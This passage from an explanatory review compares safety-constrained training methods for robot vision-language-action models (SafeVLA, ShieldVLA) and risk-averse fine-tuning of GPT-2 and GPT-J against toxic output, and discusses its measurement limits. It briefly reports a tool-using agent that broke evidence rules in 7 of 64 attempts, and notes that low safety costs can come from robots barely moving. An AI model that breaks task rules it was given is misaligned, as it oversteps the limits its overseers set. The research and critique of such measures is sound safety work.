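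In the hardest test, the robot received unfamiliar goals and instructions that almost no model could carry out. SafeVLA had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the model trained on reward alone and 14.6 for the original imitation model. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model's safety no longer depends on whether it completes the task. They also report that the robot often moved little once it found no solution, which gave it fewer chances to break anything.

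Low costs can be misleading. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a simulated racing task in which none of the 1,000 test episodes completed even one of the route's seven stages. Across six training methods, average cost rose almost in step with distance travelled, so the low costs mostly reflected cars that had barely moved. Stopping is often the right response to an impossible instruction, but a comparison of SafeVLA with the other models would be fairer if it also gave the cost per metre travelled.

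Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the pick-up task on a physical robot. They report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no failure counts. To make the transfer easier, they replaced the raw camera images with estimates of each object's position and adjusted the simulator to match the real robot's movements.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the limit on expected cost with a reachability critic trained on camera images. It pursues the task only where the critic rates the robot's state as safe, and training focuses on recovery near unsafe states. Across five sets of tasks, it reports 57 per cent less cost than SafeVLA on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

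### Training on the worst responses

SafeVLA constrains average cost, but Zhang and colleagues report that none of its test runs had a cost above 10. The model trained on reward alone had runs with costs up to 35 times SafeVLA's highest. SafeVLA's average cost for finding and picking up an object was 8.1, so either its costs on that task varied very little or the result covers only the easier tasks.

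Researchers have trained language models directly on the tail mean, but the experiments described here involve writing text, without tools or robots. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) changes the usual method of training on human preferences, in which a separate model scores each response and the language model learns to raise its average score. Training starts with the full batch of responses, because the model first needs good responses to learn from, and then gradually discards the highest-scoring ones. With 100 responses and a tail fraction of 0.4, it eventually uses only the 40 with the lowest scores.

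The models had to continue hostile film reviews in a positive tone, or toxic comments in a civil one. The table gives the average score (higher is better) on the most negative or toxic prompts.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Tail-mean training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Toxic comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Second set of toxic prompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

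The method did better in every row, though its output was slightly less fluent. The GPT-2 results are averages over three training runs, while the GPT-J result comes from one. Both models are old and small, with 117 million parameters in GPT-2 and 6 billion in GPT-J.

These scores also don't measure the tail that the method was designed to improve. Chaudhary and colleagues averaged the scores of responses to the worst prompts, which shows how the model handles difficult requests. A model could do well on that average and still occasionally produce a very toxic response. To detect this, they would have to select the worst responses, much as Tetteh and Fleming selected the episodes with the highest cost.

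For agents that use tools, a tail objective would also need a cost that depends on how serious the violation is. On the tasks with changing evidence rules, Shen's penalised agent broke a rule in 7 of 64 attempts (11 per cent). If every violation has a cost of 1, the average cost over the worst tenth of attempts is already 1, the maximum, and would stay there until the violation rate fell below 10 per cent. A fixed cost also treats an outdated report and a leak of private data as equally bad.
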